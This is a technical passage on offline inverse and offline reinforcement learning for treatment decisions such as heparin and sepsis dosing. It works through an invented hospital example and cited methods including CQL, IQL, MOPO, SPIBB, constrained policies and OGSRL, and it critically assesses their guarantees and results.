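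Zeng and colleagues prove that the learned model needs to be accurate only in the states and actions that the expert visits. For a finite number of states, the required number of transitions grows with the number of visited state-action pairs times the number of visited states. Given enough data, the fitted reward explains the expert's choices almost as well as the best available reward would. The proof doesn't show that this is the expert's true reward. It also weights the model's errors by how often the expert took each action, so the model could be badly wrong about an action the expert rarely took, such as giving severe patients the standard dose, without much effect on the result.

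### Results on simulated robots

Zeng and colleagues gave each program 5,000 expert demonstrations. The programs that used a learned model also received other records, either from a mediocre policy alone or a mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour. One of these programs was *CLARE*, an earlier method by Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023). The scores are total rewards, measured by the simulator's true reward and averaged over six training runs with different random starts.

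| Robot | Other records | Offline ML-IRL | Behaviour cloning | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Mediocre | 7,641 | 4,472 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Half-cheetah | Mixed | 11,231 | 4,472 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Hopper | Mediocre | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper | Mixed | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Walker | Mediocre | 3,989 | 2,329 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker | Mixed | 4,201 | 2,329 | 960 | 5,384 |

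Offline ML-IRL came within 8% of the expert's performance on the half-cheetah when the additional records included expert behaviour, as the theory would suggest. With mediocre records on the hopper, it did worse than simple cloning. Where it beat cloning, the additional records probably explain some of the difference, because the cloning program was trained only on the expert demonstrations.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the reward would carry over to a different set of records. They used the reward learned with the mixed records to score transitions from the second set, then trained a new policy on those scores. The new policy did about as well as one trained by IRL directly on the second set. But both sets came from the same robot under the same physics, so the test is little evidence that a reward would carry over to a hospital with a new device.

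OffSim learns the model and the reward together. Training pushes the model to produce next states that earn a high reward, and pushes the reward to score recorded transitions above those the model generates. Ahn and colleagues then train a policy in the resulting simulator. The policy scored 11,620 on the half-cheetah task with equal amounts of expert and mediocre data, compared with 9,468 for Offline ML-IRL and 4,770 for CLARE.

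CLARE's score there is more than seven times what Zeng and colleagues reported for their mixed records. CLARE tries to match all the data it receives, and Zeng and colleagues attribute its low scores to having few expert demonstrations among many non-expert ones. A hospital that can't identify which of its doctors are experts should therefore be careful about relying on either ranking.

OffSim's simulator also didn't work well with every learning algorithm. With the same half-cheetah data, a second algorithm scored 10,766 and a third scored 297. Ahn and colleagues attribute the third algorithm's low score to their limit of five simulated steps at a time, which it couldn't use well. They could discover this failure because they had the true simulator to test in.

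### Heparin doses and discharge summaries

*OMG-RL* (Lim and Lee, 2024) applied offline IRL to dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. It used hourly records of intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the hospital database described above, and treated the clinicians as experts. Earlier clinical work had mostly inferred weights for a few chosen indicators, but OMG-RL trained a neural-network reward from the dosing records, along with a learned model and a policy that chose among six dose levels.

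The policy was trained to improve its score on the inferred reward, and that score rose during training. Its score also rose on a separate reward based on aPTT, a measure of clotting time that clinicians use to adjust heparin. That reward is close to 1 when the clotting time is between 60 and 100 seconds and close to −1 otherwise. The second improvement is better evidence that the program had captured something clinicians care about. But the policy was trained in a learned model, so the result doesn't show what would happen to patients. Lim and Lee also left aPTT out of the state, so the program had to account for the clinicians' doses without the measurement that guided many of them.

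More data didn't reliably help. The policy's score rose from 11.7 with 100 patients to 19.5 with 500, then fell to 12.7 with 1,500. Lim and Lee suggest this was because the quality of the recorded treatment varied. They don't specify which reward produced these scores. If it was the inferred one, each run had its own scale, so the scores aren't comparable.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, take their evidence of what is best from what doctors wrote about each patient afterwards, rather than from the doses they gave. They point out that clinicians' skill and hospitals' protocols vary too much for doses to be good evidence. A language model read the discharge summaries from 25,370 intensive-care stays and scored each stay from 1, for a rapid death, to 5, for survival with a good recovery. It also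 rated how much each summary revealed about the sepsis treatment, so that uninformative summaries would count for less.

The program then learned a reward for each four-hour step of treatment, such that stays with higher scores would have higher totals. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the totals for two stays, the probability that the first is the better one is

$$\frac{\exp(R_i)}{\exp(R_i) + \exp(R_j)}$$

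This is the maximum-entropy formula again, with a choice between two patients' stays in place of a choice between two doses.

Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. Their agreement with the language model was 0.910 on a scale where 1 is perfect, almost the same as their agreement with one another (0.917). The learned reward rose with the score in patients whose stays the program hadn't trained on. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and trained again, the reward's correlations with clinical outcomes almost vanished. A version of the reward showed a similar pattern of correlations in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

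These checks are better evidence that the language model read the summaries correctly than that the rewards for particular doses are right. Every stay that ended in death scored 1 or 2, so a correlation with mortality was close to guaranteed. The program also had to divide the credit for a whole stay among individual doses. A patient who was less ill than the chart suggested would tend to need less of the drug and get a better summary, which could make low doses look beneficial.

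The same problem affects the test of the policy trained on this reward. Patients whose doctors departed further from the policy's recommendations died more often, spent fewer days free of organ support and received more treatment. Tan and colleagues adjusted for recorded severity, and they found no consistent pattern when they tested a policy of random doses. But the learned policy recommended little treatment for milder cases, so the largest departures may have occurred when doctors saw a patient getting worse. Tan and colleagues present these results as associations and call for testing before clinical use.

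### Checking an inferred reward

A policy's score on the inferred reward shows only whether the training worked. Predicting experts' choices in held-out records is a more useful test because it can expose a reward that doesn't fit. But it can't distinguish among the rewards in Cao and colleagues' formula, since they all predict the same choices.

A researcher needs the effects of the actions to change in order to tell those rewards apart. The hospital could fit rewards to records from before it bought the device, use each reward to predict the doses doctors gave afterward, and compare the predictions with the actual doses. A new treatment guideline would be less useful, because it might change the doctors' beliefs or the rules they follow without changing how the drug works.

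A researcher could also use doctors' judgments to compare two candidate rewards. The researcher would pick pairs of patient histories that the rewards rank differently, then ask doctors which patient had the better course of treatment, without telling them how either reward ranks the pair. The pairs should include patients with similar outcomes but different doses, because otherwise the doctors' answers may only confirm that survival is better than death.

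In the invented hospital, the simplest check would be to ask the doctors why they gave severe patients the high dose. If they wanted to protect the patients' kidneys, a reward based on survival alone leaves out one of their goals. If they expected more patients to survive, the 3.66 reflects a belief about the drug, which can only be tested with data on outcomes.

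## What theory says about improving on the expert

Unlike copying the doctors, offline reinforcement learning uses data on whether patients survived. It can find a treatment that works better than the doctors' usual one, but it can also wrongly favor a treatment because the few patients who received it happened to survive.

Most offline methods build on Q-learning. Here $Q(s,a)$ assumes that the program makes the best choices after action $a$, rather than carrying on as the expert would. For every recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, the program moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

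$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning's final policy takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. The invented hospital makes only one decision per patient, so $Q$ is the recorded survival rate. Q-learning therefore gives everyone the standard dose and predicts that 86.0% will survive. Of the 83 extra survivors it predicts per 1,000 patients, 78 are severe cases, and the evidence for those 78 comes from the same ten patients.

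### Why the maximum picks lucky actions

Suppose the two doses were equally good for severe patients, with 60% surviving on either. There would still be about a one in six chance that eight or more of the ten patients on the standard dose survived. If the doctors had tried five unusual treatments, including this one, on ten severe patients each, and all had the same true survival rate of 60%, the chance of seeing at least 80% survival in one or more of them would be about 60%. Taking the maximum of the observed rates selects a lucky result and ignores the unlucky ones, so the errors don't cancel out.

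When decisions follow one another, a program that overrates a treatment for tomorrow also overrates everything done today that leads to it. A neural network adds to the problem because it outputs a value for every action, including doses that no doctor ever ordered. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*. A program that can experiment would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but a program limited to fixed records can't make that correction.

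Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of a standard algorithm on the same data from a simulated one-legged hopper. One copy chose the actions that produced the data, while the other only received the records. The second copy did much worse in every trial because it could not test its own mistaken estimates. In another test, the records came entirely from an expert, but the program overestimated the value of actions the expert would not have taken and soon began taking them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar failures on Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their data.

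### Staying close to the data

Batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, is the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues propose. In its simplest form, it takes the maximum only over actions that appear in the records $\mathcal{D}$ for that state:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

This doesn't work directly for infusion rates or valve positions, since the records rarely contain the same value twice. For these, BCQ trains a second network to generate candidate actions that resemble the recorded ones, adjusts each slightly, and picks the one with the highest $Q$. The method comes close to behaviour cloning with a single candidate and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with very many candidates and large adjustments. The full algorithm also gives extra weight to the lower of two networks' estimates, which makes it more cautious about unfamiliar states.

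If an action in a given state always has the same result, one record is enough to learn that result. The simple form then does at least as well as the policy behind the records, starting from any recorded state. Patients don't respond so predictably. In the invented hospital, ten severe patients got the standard dose, so the rule allows it and the program still gives it to everyone. A developer could instead allow only actions that doctors chose in at least 10% of similar cases, which would rule out the standard dose for severe patients.

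A policy trained to stay close to several experts at once can also end up resembling none of them. If half the doctors infuse a drug slowly and half infuse it fast for a short time, the policy may learn a middle rate that neither group would use. *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving more weight to the recorded actions nearest the policy's current choice, so that the policy can follow one group.

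### Lowering the value of rare actions

Another remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated values of actions with little data and then choosing the action with the highest resulting value. With a table of survival rates, the program can use the lower end of each rate's 95% confidence interval. The bounds below use Wilson's formula, which gives a slightly narrower interval for the ten patients than the one quoted at the start.

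| Severity | Dose | Patients | Recorded survival | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Standard | 500 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Mild | High | 100 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Severe | Standard | 10 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Severe | High | 390 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The program now gives mild cases the standard dose and keeps severe cases on the high dose, for an expected survival rate of 78.0%. The decision about severe cases is close. If 16 of 20 patients had survived on the standard dose instead of 8 of 10, the lower bound would have been 0.58, and the program would have switched every severe patient to it.

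Counting patients stops working when charts contain dozens of measurements and no two are alike. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, builds the caution into training instead. For a policy $\pi$ that the program is considering and a behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, it minimises the average over the records of

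$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2$$

The second term is the usual one, which fits $Q$ to the recorded results. The first term pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favours and pushes up the values of those the doctors favoured. In a table, the two balance when each $Q$ is below its target by

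$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

A policy that always gives severe patients the standard dose has $\pi = 1$ where the doctors had $\pi_\beta = 0.025$, so CQL subtracts $39\alpha$ from its recorded 80%. A policy that always gives them the high dose loses only about $0.03\alpha$. Any $\alpha$ above roughly 0.005 therefore keeps severe patients on the high dose. If $\alpha$ is large enough, CQL will, with high probability, not overestimate a policy's value.

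This penalty depends on the proportion of cases in which the doctors chose an action, not on the number of cases. With a hundred times the records, 1,000 severe patients would have had the standard dose and a survival rate of 80% would be strong evidence, but the penalty would still be $39\alpha$. To lower it, the developer would have to reduce $\alpha$, which the theory permits as the records grow. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) equates the underestimate with the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. CQL therefore underestimates a policy more the further it departs from the doctors' habits, even when the departure improves treatment.

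That is a drawback when the doctors' usual treatment isn't the best one. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) therefore resamples the records so that rare treatments appear more often. Repeating each of the ten invented patients 13 times would raise the standard dose's share among severe cases to 25% and cut its penalty to $3\alpha$. The program would then be more likely to choose that dose, but it would still have only ten patients' worth of information about it.

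### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions during training. As Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, the program learns $Q(s,a)$ together with a value $V(s)$ for each state. It chooses $V$ to minimise the average, over recorded actions, of

$$\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2$$

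The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the doctors' choices. At $\tau = 0.9$, the loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so $V$ moves up towards the value of the best recorded action. The program then trains $Q$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, which contains no maximum over actions.

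For the severe patients, $V$ is 0.605 at $\tau = 0.5$, 0.638 at 0.9 and 0.743 at 0.99, and it approaches 0.8 as $\tau$ approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau = 0.7$ as a compromise between exploiting the best recorded actions and limiting errors from noise.

IQL averages over outcomes before identifying good actions. Without this step, with $\tau$ close to 1, it would rate both doses close to 1 because some patients survived on each. Averaging removes this error, but an average over ten patients still depends a good deal on luck.

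IQL gets a policy by copying the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$. The developer sets $\beta$, and raising it gradually moves the policy away from the doctors' habits. At $\beta = 10$, the standard dose's share among severe patients rises from 2.5% to about 16%. It passes one half only when $\beta$ exceeds 18.3, because $\beta$ times the recorded advantage of 0.2 has to exceed the doctors' preference of 3.66 from the previous section.

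IQL and BCQ can also improve on every expert in the records without trying anything new. Suppose one doctor handles the first day of treatment well and another handles the second day well. The program can combine their approaches, even if no patient received both, as long as the first doctor's patients reach states in which the second doctor has treated people. Kostrikov and colleagues found that simpler methods, which estimate the value of the behaviour policy and improve on it once, did very poorly on tasks that require such combinations.

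### Penalising an uncertain model

A program that practises in a learned model may find a policy that works only because the model is wrong. MOPO, the method of Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, as Offline ML-IRL does, so the reward becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action. Let $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ be the total of $u$ that a policy $\pi$ can expect to run up in the model, with later steps discounted. Provided that $u$ is never smaller than the actual error, the true value of MOPO's policy is at least

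$$J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi)$$

for every policy $\pi$. The doctors' own policy stays where the model has plenty of data, so its $\varepsilon_u$ should be small, and MOPO should do at least nearly as well as the doctors. But nobody knows the actual error. In practice MOPO trains several networks and takes the largest of their predicted standard deviations as $u$, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

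*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In its model, taking an unknown action leads to HALT, a state with a large negative reward and no way out. The practical version treats an action as unknown if several networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* explains. MOPO's policy can take a few uncertain steps if the expected reward is worth the penalty, whereas MOReL stops the simulated run at once. In a hospital, those uncertain steps would be treatments whose effects on the patient are hard to predict.

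A good model can help a program outperform everyone in the records. Yu and colleagues trained MOPO on records of a simulated robot running, with a new reward for jumping, and it scored 4,017, against 1,809 for the best recorded run. But a program that uses a model can also do worse than the expert in its records. On hopper data, half of it from an expert, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while cloning scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also observes that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance when the data include it.

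### Falling back on the expert

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, propose a rule that a doctor could check by hand. Their method, SPIBB, needs the behaviour policy and a minimum number of records, $N_\wedge$. If the records contain action $a$ in state $s$ fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, the program keeps the expert's probability for it:

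$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N_\wedge$$

The remaining probability goes to the best action with enough records. With a threshold of 50, the only combination in the invented hospital that has too few records is the standard dose for severe cases, so the program gives that dose to 2.5% of severe patients and the high dose to the rest, as the doctors did. Both doses have enough records for mild cases, so the program gives all mild patients the better one, the standard dose. The expected survival rate is 78.2%.

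The gain of half a point over the doctors comes entirely from mild cases, so it doesn't depend on the ten severe patients. It could still be due to chance. Mild patients did 5 points better on the standard dose, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2.5 to 12.5 points.

A variant lets the program reduce the probability of a rare action but never increase it. If only two of the ten severe patients had survived, the program would stop giving severe patients the standard dose under this variant. Laroche and colleagues found the variant safer and usually better in their experiments, although it lacks the original's guarantee.

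That guarantee can require a lot of data. The paper gives a formula for how many records each state-action pair needs to ensure, with probability $1-\delta$, a policy within $\zeta$ of the best. For the invented hospital, with $\zeta$ equal to 5 percentage points and $\delta = 0.05$, it requires about 20,700 patients for each combination of severity and dose. At a threshold of 50, the safety bound allows a loss of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. In practice, researchers choose the threshold by experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used 10 in its tests. In the invented hospital, the ten severe patients would just meet that threshold, and SPIBB would put everyone on the standard dose.

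### The price of caution

How much caution lowers overall survival depends on the true survival rate of severe patients on the standard dose. The table below shows overall survival if that rate is the recorded 80% or either end of the Wilson interval, assuming the other three recorded rates are correct.

| Policy | If the rate is 49% | If it is 80% | If it is 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors' policy | 77.4% | 77.7% | 77.8% |
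| Greedy: standard dose for all | 73.6% | 86.0% | 91.6% |
| Pessimistic: choose by lower bound | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| SPIBB with a threshold of 50 | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.3% |

Compared with the greedy policy, pessimism loses 80 lives per 1,000 patients if the recorded rate is right and saves 44 if the true rate is 49%. The greedy policy saves more lives whenever the true rate is above 60%, which looks more likely than not on these records alone. A hospital might still refuse to switch the treatment of 400 people on the evidence of ten, especially if it suspects that those ten were unusual.

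The pessimistic policy never gives severe patients the standard dose, so a hospital following it would never learn whether the dose works for them. SPIBB gives it to ten in every 400, as the doctors did, so several more years of records might show whether it works. A hospital that wanted to know sooner would need a trial.

### What the guarantees assume

Better algorithms can't remove the need for coverage. Suppose the standard dose saves 80% of severe patients in one world and 55% in another. The doctors' records could show eight survivors out of ten in either world; in the second, they would show eight or more about one time in ten. Switching everyone to the standard dose would raise survival by 8 percentage points in the first world and lower it by 2 in the second, while staying with the high dose would forgo the 8-point gain. No algorithm can make the right choice in both worlds, because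 it receives the same records in each.

The same argument applies more strongly to a drug that nobody in the records ever took. Kidambi and colleagues extend this to a bound for problems with many steps. With unlimited data, the gap between MOReL's policy and the best one depends on how soon the best policy would take an unknown action. The gap can be large if that happens on the first day, but discounting makes it small if it happens only after many steps. They also prove a lower bound for every offline algorithm, which matches MOReL's guarantee up to logarithmic factors. Another method could therefore do better on particular problems, but its worst-case guarantee couldn't be much better.

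The proofs also depend on the Markov assumption. If the state "severe" covers both patients with failing kidneys and patients without, the 60% survival rate is an average over two groups who may need different doses. A policy that looks safe on that average can still harm one of the groups. Several guarantees also assume a known reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the analysis of MOReL to a version that learns the reward from the data, but the rewards in the data still have to measure what the hospital cares about.

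Hidden confounding breaks the guarantees, and none of these penalties can detect it. Suppose a hundred severe patients got the standard dose because they were sitting up and talking, which the charts didn't record. SPIBB would count enough records to stop copying the doctors. Several networks trained on the same charts would make similar predictions, so MOPO and MOReL would treat those predictions as reliable.

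### Planning for a hidden cause

A program can allow for hidden confounding by assuming the worst about every patient whose doctor chose a different action. For a single decision, let $\bar R(s,a)$ be the average recorded reward and $r_{\min}$ the lowest possible reward. The true value of giving everyone in state $s$ the action $a$ is then at least

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\bar R(s,a) + \big(1 - \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big)\, r_{\min}$$

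In the invented hospital, ten of the 400 severe patients received the standard dose, and eight of them survived. Nobody knows how the other 390 would have done on it, so survival could have been anywhere from 2% to 99.5% if all 400 had received it. For the high dose, the range is only 58.5% to 61%, because 390 of the patients received it. The worst-case rule therefore keeps severe patients on the high dose, and the same calculation selects the standard dose for mild patients.

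This is the same policy that the Wilson bounds selected, but its guaranteed survival rate is now 68.4% (the 450 mild and 234 severe patients who survived on the chosen dose), below the 77.7% the doctors achieved. For a single decision, this bound can never prove that a new policy beats the doctors, because it counts only patients who survived on the recommended dose and assumes that everyone else would die on it. It can still help in choosing among policies. More records of the same kind don't narrow these ranges.

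Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, extend this kind of bound to continuous actions. For a series of decisions, the worst case also includes moving to the worst possible next state. That would make almost any policy look terrible, so their program replaces it with something milder. It trains several $Q$ networks on the same records, along with a *discriminator*, a network that estimates how closely an action resembles the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's output, between 0 and 1, the program values an action at

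$$D(s,a)\,\overline{Q}(s,a) + \big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\min_i Q_i(s,a)$$

where $\overline{Q}$ is the networks' average. Actions like the expert's get the average estimate, and unfamiliar ones get the lowest.

The test used 25 simulated robot tasks. The expert acted on the exact positions of objects, but the program received only small camera images in which one object could hide another. On average, the new method succeeded about 1.2 times as often as the same algorithm without the correction. Some tasks remained almost unsolved, and Li and colleagues suggest that limited data or the difficulty of interpreting images may be the reason.

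The result is weaker evidence about confounding than the theorem might suggest. Networks trained on the same confounded records can all make the same error, so even their lowest estimate may be too high. The formula also closely resembles ordinary pessimism, which could explain part of the improvement even if confounding played no role.

The theorem requires a known lower limit on the reward, which survival provides, and a hidden factor that is redrawn at every step. The second condition fits brief disturbances better than patients' lasting traits. If doctors can see that a patient is frail but the chart doesn't record it, that hidden fact affects every dose during the stay.

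## Building limits into the policy, and learning them from experts

Pessimism protects patients from treatments with little evidence behind them, but not from a harm that the records show clearly and the reward leaves out. Suppose the high dose in the invented hospital damages the kidneys of 20% of patients, and the standard dose those of 5%. A program rewarded only for survival would ignore the difference. The developer could reduce the reward for each case of kidney damage, but would then have to decide how many cases are worth one life. People may find it easier to agree on a limit, such as kidney damage in at most 8% of patients.

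### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step alongside the reward. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the limit. The standard way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price $\mu$ on each unit of cost and maximises

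$$J_r(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \kappa\big)$$

The program finds the best policy for the current penalty weight. If that policy exceeds the limit $\kappa$, the program raises the weight. If the policy is below the limit, the program lowers the weight, though never below zero. It repeats these steps until the weight settles. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) uses a procedure of this type, dual gradient descent, to train a policy that imitates experts and keeps to the constraints in their demonstrations.

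In the invented hospital, the pessimistic survival estimates for severe patients were 55% on the high dose and 49% on the standard dose. The high dose adds 0.06 to the probability of survival and 0.15 to the probability of kidney damage, so the two doses are equally good when the weight on kidney damage is 0.4. At any lower weight, every severe patient gets the high dose and 11% of all patients suffer kidney damage. At any higher weight, no one gets the high dose and the rate falls to 5%. The only way to reach the 8% limit exactly is to keep the weight at 0.4 and give the high dose to a random half of the severe patients. A hospital might well refuse to choose patients at random, and would then have to accept the 5% policy or a different limit.

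A program that learns only from logged data has to estimate cost as well as reward, so a dangerous policy can look safe where the data are sparse. Discounting adds another error, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a harm at step 100 counts for only 37% as much as the same harm at the start. *C2IQL* (Liu et al., 2025) corrects for this in a version of implicit Q-learning by training a model to recover undiscounted costs, and it can also work with different cost limits. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts by learning a conservatively safe policy, because methods that balance reward against cost often sacrifice one for the other.

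### What an average can hide

The limit $\kappa$ applies to the average harm across patients. Suppose it is 0.1, and consider two hypothetical policies. One causes every patient a harm of 0.1, perhaps a mild headache. The other causes 1% of patients a harm of 10 and leaves the rest unharmed. Both policies average 0.1, so both meet the limit.

| Measure | Small harm to everyone | Large harm to 1% |
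|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average harm among the worst-off 5% | 0.1 | 2 |
| Chance of a harm above 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Largest harm | 0.1 | 10 |

Both policies meet the expected-cost limit. An average can also hide differences between groups. When half the patients with severe cases get the high dose, the rate of kidney damage is 8% overall but 12.5% among severe cases.

A limit on tail risk restricts the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases, a measure called conditional value at risk. Limiting this average to 0.1 in the worst 5% of cases would rule out the second policy. A *chance constraint* caps the probability that something bad happens. The strictest form requires, with probability one, that no step breaks the limit. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) defines the problem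 this way.

Stricter limits need more evidence. If none of 300 recorded patients suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still be about 1%, the rate in the table. Records can't prove that a harm never happens. A program can enforce an absolute limit on its own actions, such as a maximum dose, but it can't guarantee that a patient's blood oxygen will stay above 92%, because the patient's response is partly random.

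### Blocking an action at run time

A limit used in training shapes the policy, but doesn't stop a bad action once the policy is in use. Engineers can stop bad actions by adding a filter that checks each action the policy outputs against fixed rules. If an action breaks a rule, the system takes the nearest permitted action, switches to a simple fallback controller or hands the decision to a person. The filter enforces the rules however badly the policy was trained, and a doctor or engineer can read them. Industrial plants have long used separate safety systems on a similar principle.

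A rule that looks only at the next action can intervene too late. When a fast car is ten metres from a wall, no available action is safe, so the filter must act while braking still works. A *control barrier function* gives one way to do this. It assigns each state a number $B(s)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter permits an action only if the next state satisfies

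$$B(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,B(s)$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The system can then approach the edge but not cross it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses experts' behaviour to find where the danger begins. The filter also has to predict $s'$, so without a simulator it depends on a learned model or on known physics.

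The fallback has to be safe too. Suddenly stopping a drug that supports blood pressure could do more harm than the dose the filter blocked. A doctor who takes over needs time and an account of what the program has done so far. If the filter often overrides the policy, the patient's course also departs from the policy's training data, which makes its next proposals less reliable.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, argue that such corrections aren't feasible in medical treatment, and build the protection into training instead. Their claim seems too strong for a tool they intend as decision support, because a program that recommends a dose every four hours leaves time for a rule or a doctor to reject it.

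### Keeping the whole course of treatment within the records

Offline methods such as conservative Q-learning discourage unusual actions. Yan and colleagues' method, OGSRL, also discourages unusual states, because a series of ordinary actions can lead to one. For example, doctors may often give a large volume of fluid, but rarely five times in a row. A policy that did this would take a familiar action each time, but by the fifth dose the patient could be in a condition that rarely appears in the records.

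OGSRL works in three steps:

1. It trains a *guardian*, a classifier that marks each combination of state and action as inside or outside the data. In practice, the guardian estimates how densely the records cover the area around the combination and rejects it if the density is below a threshold.
2. It builds a learned model that predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases.
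3. It trains a policy in that model to maximise reward, subject to limits on the medical costs and on the expected number of steps outside the data, with later steps discounted.

The limit on steps outside the data also applies to an average, but here that is enough to bound the chance of leaving the data. If a policy leaves at any point in the first $H$ steps, its discounted count is at least $\gamma^H$, so the chance of leaving is at most the limit divided by $\gamma^H$. With a limit of 0.05, 20 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 6%. This works because each step counts as either 0 or 1, so a low average can't hide a rare step that counts for far more.

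The developer must tighten the medical limits in training by at least the learned model's error. Yan and colleagues prove that a policy meeting these tighter limits in the model will, with high probability, also meet the medical limits on real patients and earn nearly the best reward possible under them. Meeting a limit here means keeping the expected cost below it, so the guarantee has the weakness described above.

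The error term in the proof contains

$$h^{\zeta} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N h^{2n+m}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $n$ and $m$ count the measurements in the state and the action, $h$ is how far apart two cases can be and still count as similar, $\zeta$ (at most 1) describes how smoothly the data vary, and $\delta$ is an allowed probability of failure. The sepsis application has 13 state variables and two drug doses, so $2n+m = 28$. Halving $h$ makes the first part smaller, but keeping the second part the same then takes $2^{28}$ times as many records, or about 270 million times. The dataset has at most about 380,000 four-hour periods. The theorem therefore describes what would happen with unlimited data and gives this hospital no usable safety margin.

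Another of the paper's formulas gives an implausibly low figure for the number of records the guardian needs. With a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives 13 records to map a region in 15 dimensions. This may be an error in the exponents. Hoeffding's inequality, which is often used in such proofs, squares the tolerance instead of the number of records and would give about 15,000.

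### What OGSRL did with sepsis records

Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. The policy chose the amount of intravenous fluid and the dose of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Its reward was higher when the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, was lower. The two medical limits, taken from clinical guidelines, were blood oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

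| Policy | Decisions close to the clinicians' | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Learned model, medical limits, no guardian | 0.004% | none obtained |
| Learned model, guardian, no medical limits | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| OGSRL (learned model, medical limits, guardian) | 54.9% | 1.38% |

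The strongest result here is that, without the guardian, the policy almost never agreed with the clinicians, and its simulated patients strayed so far from the data that the researchers couldn't estimate mortality. The policy's medical limits didn't prevent this, because a limit on blood oxygen is of little use when the model predicting the oxygen is wrong.

The 78% fall in estimated mortality is much weaker evidence. Yan and colleagues calculated it by simulating patients in a nearest-neighbour model, and OGSRL was trained in a model of the same kind. A policy that exploited the model's errors in training could score well in the test for the same reason. Conservative Q-learning learned directly from the records, so the comparison with it favours OGSRL. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%.

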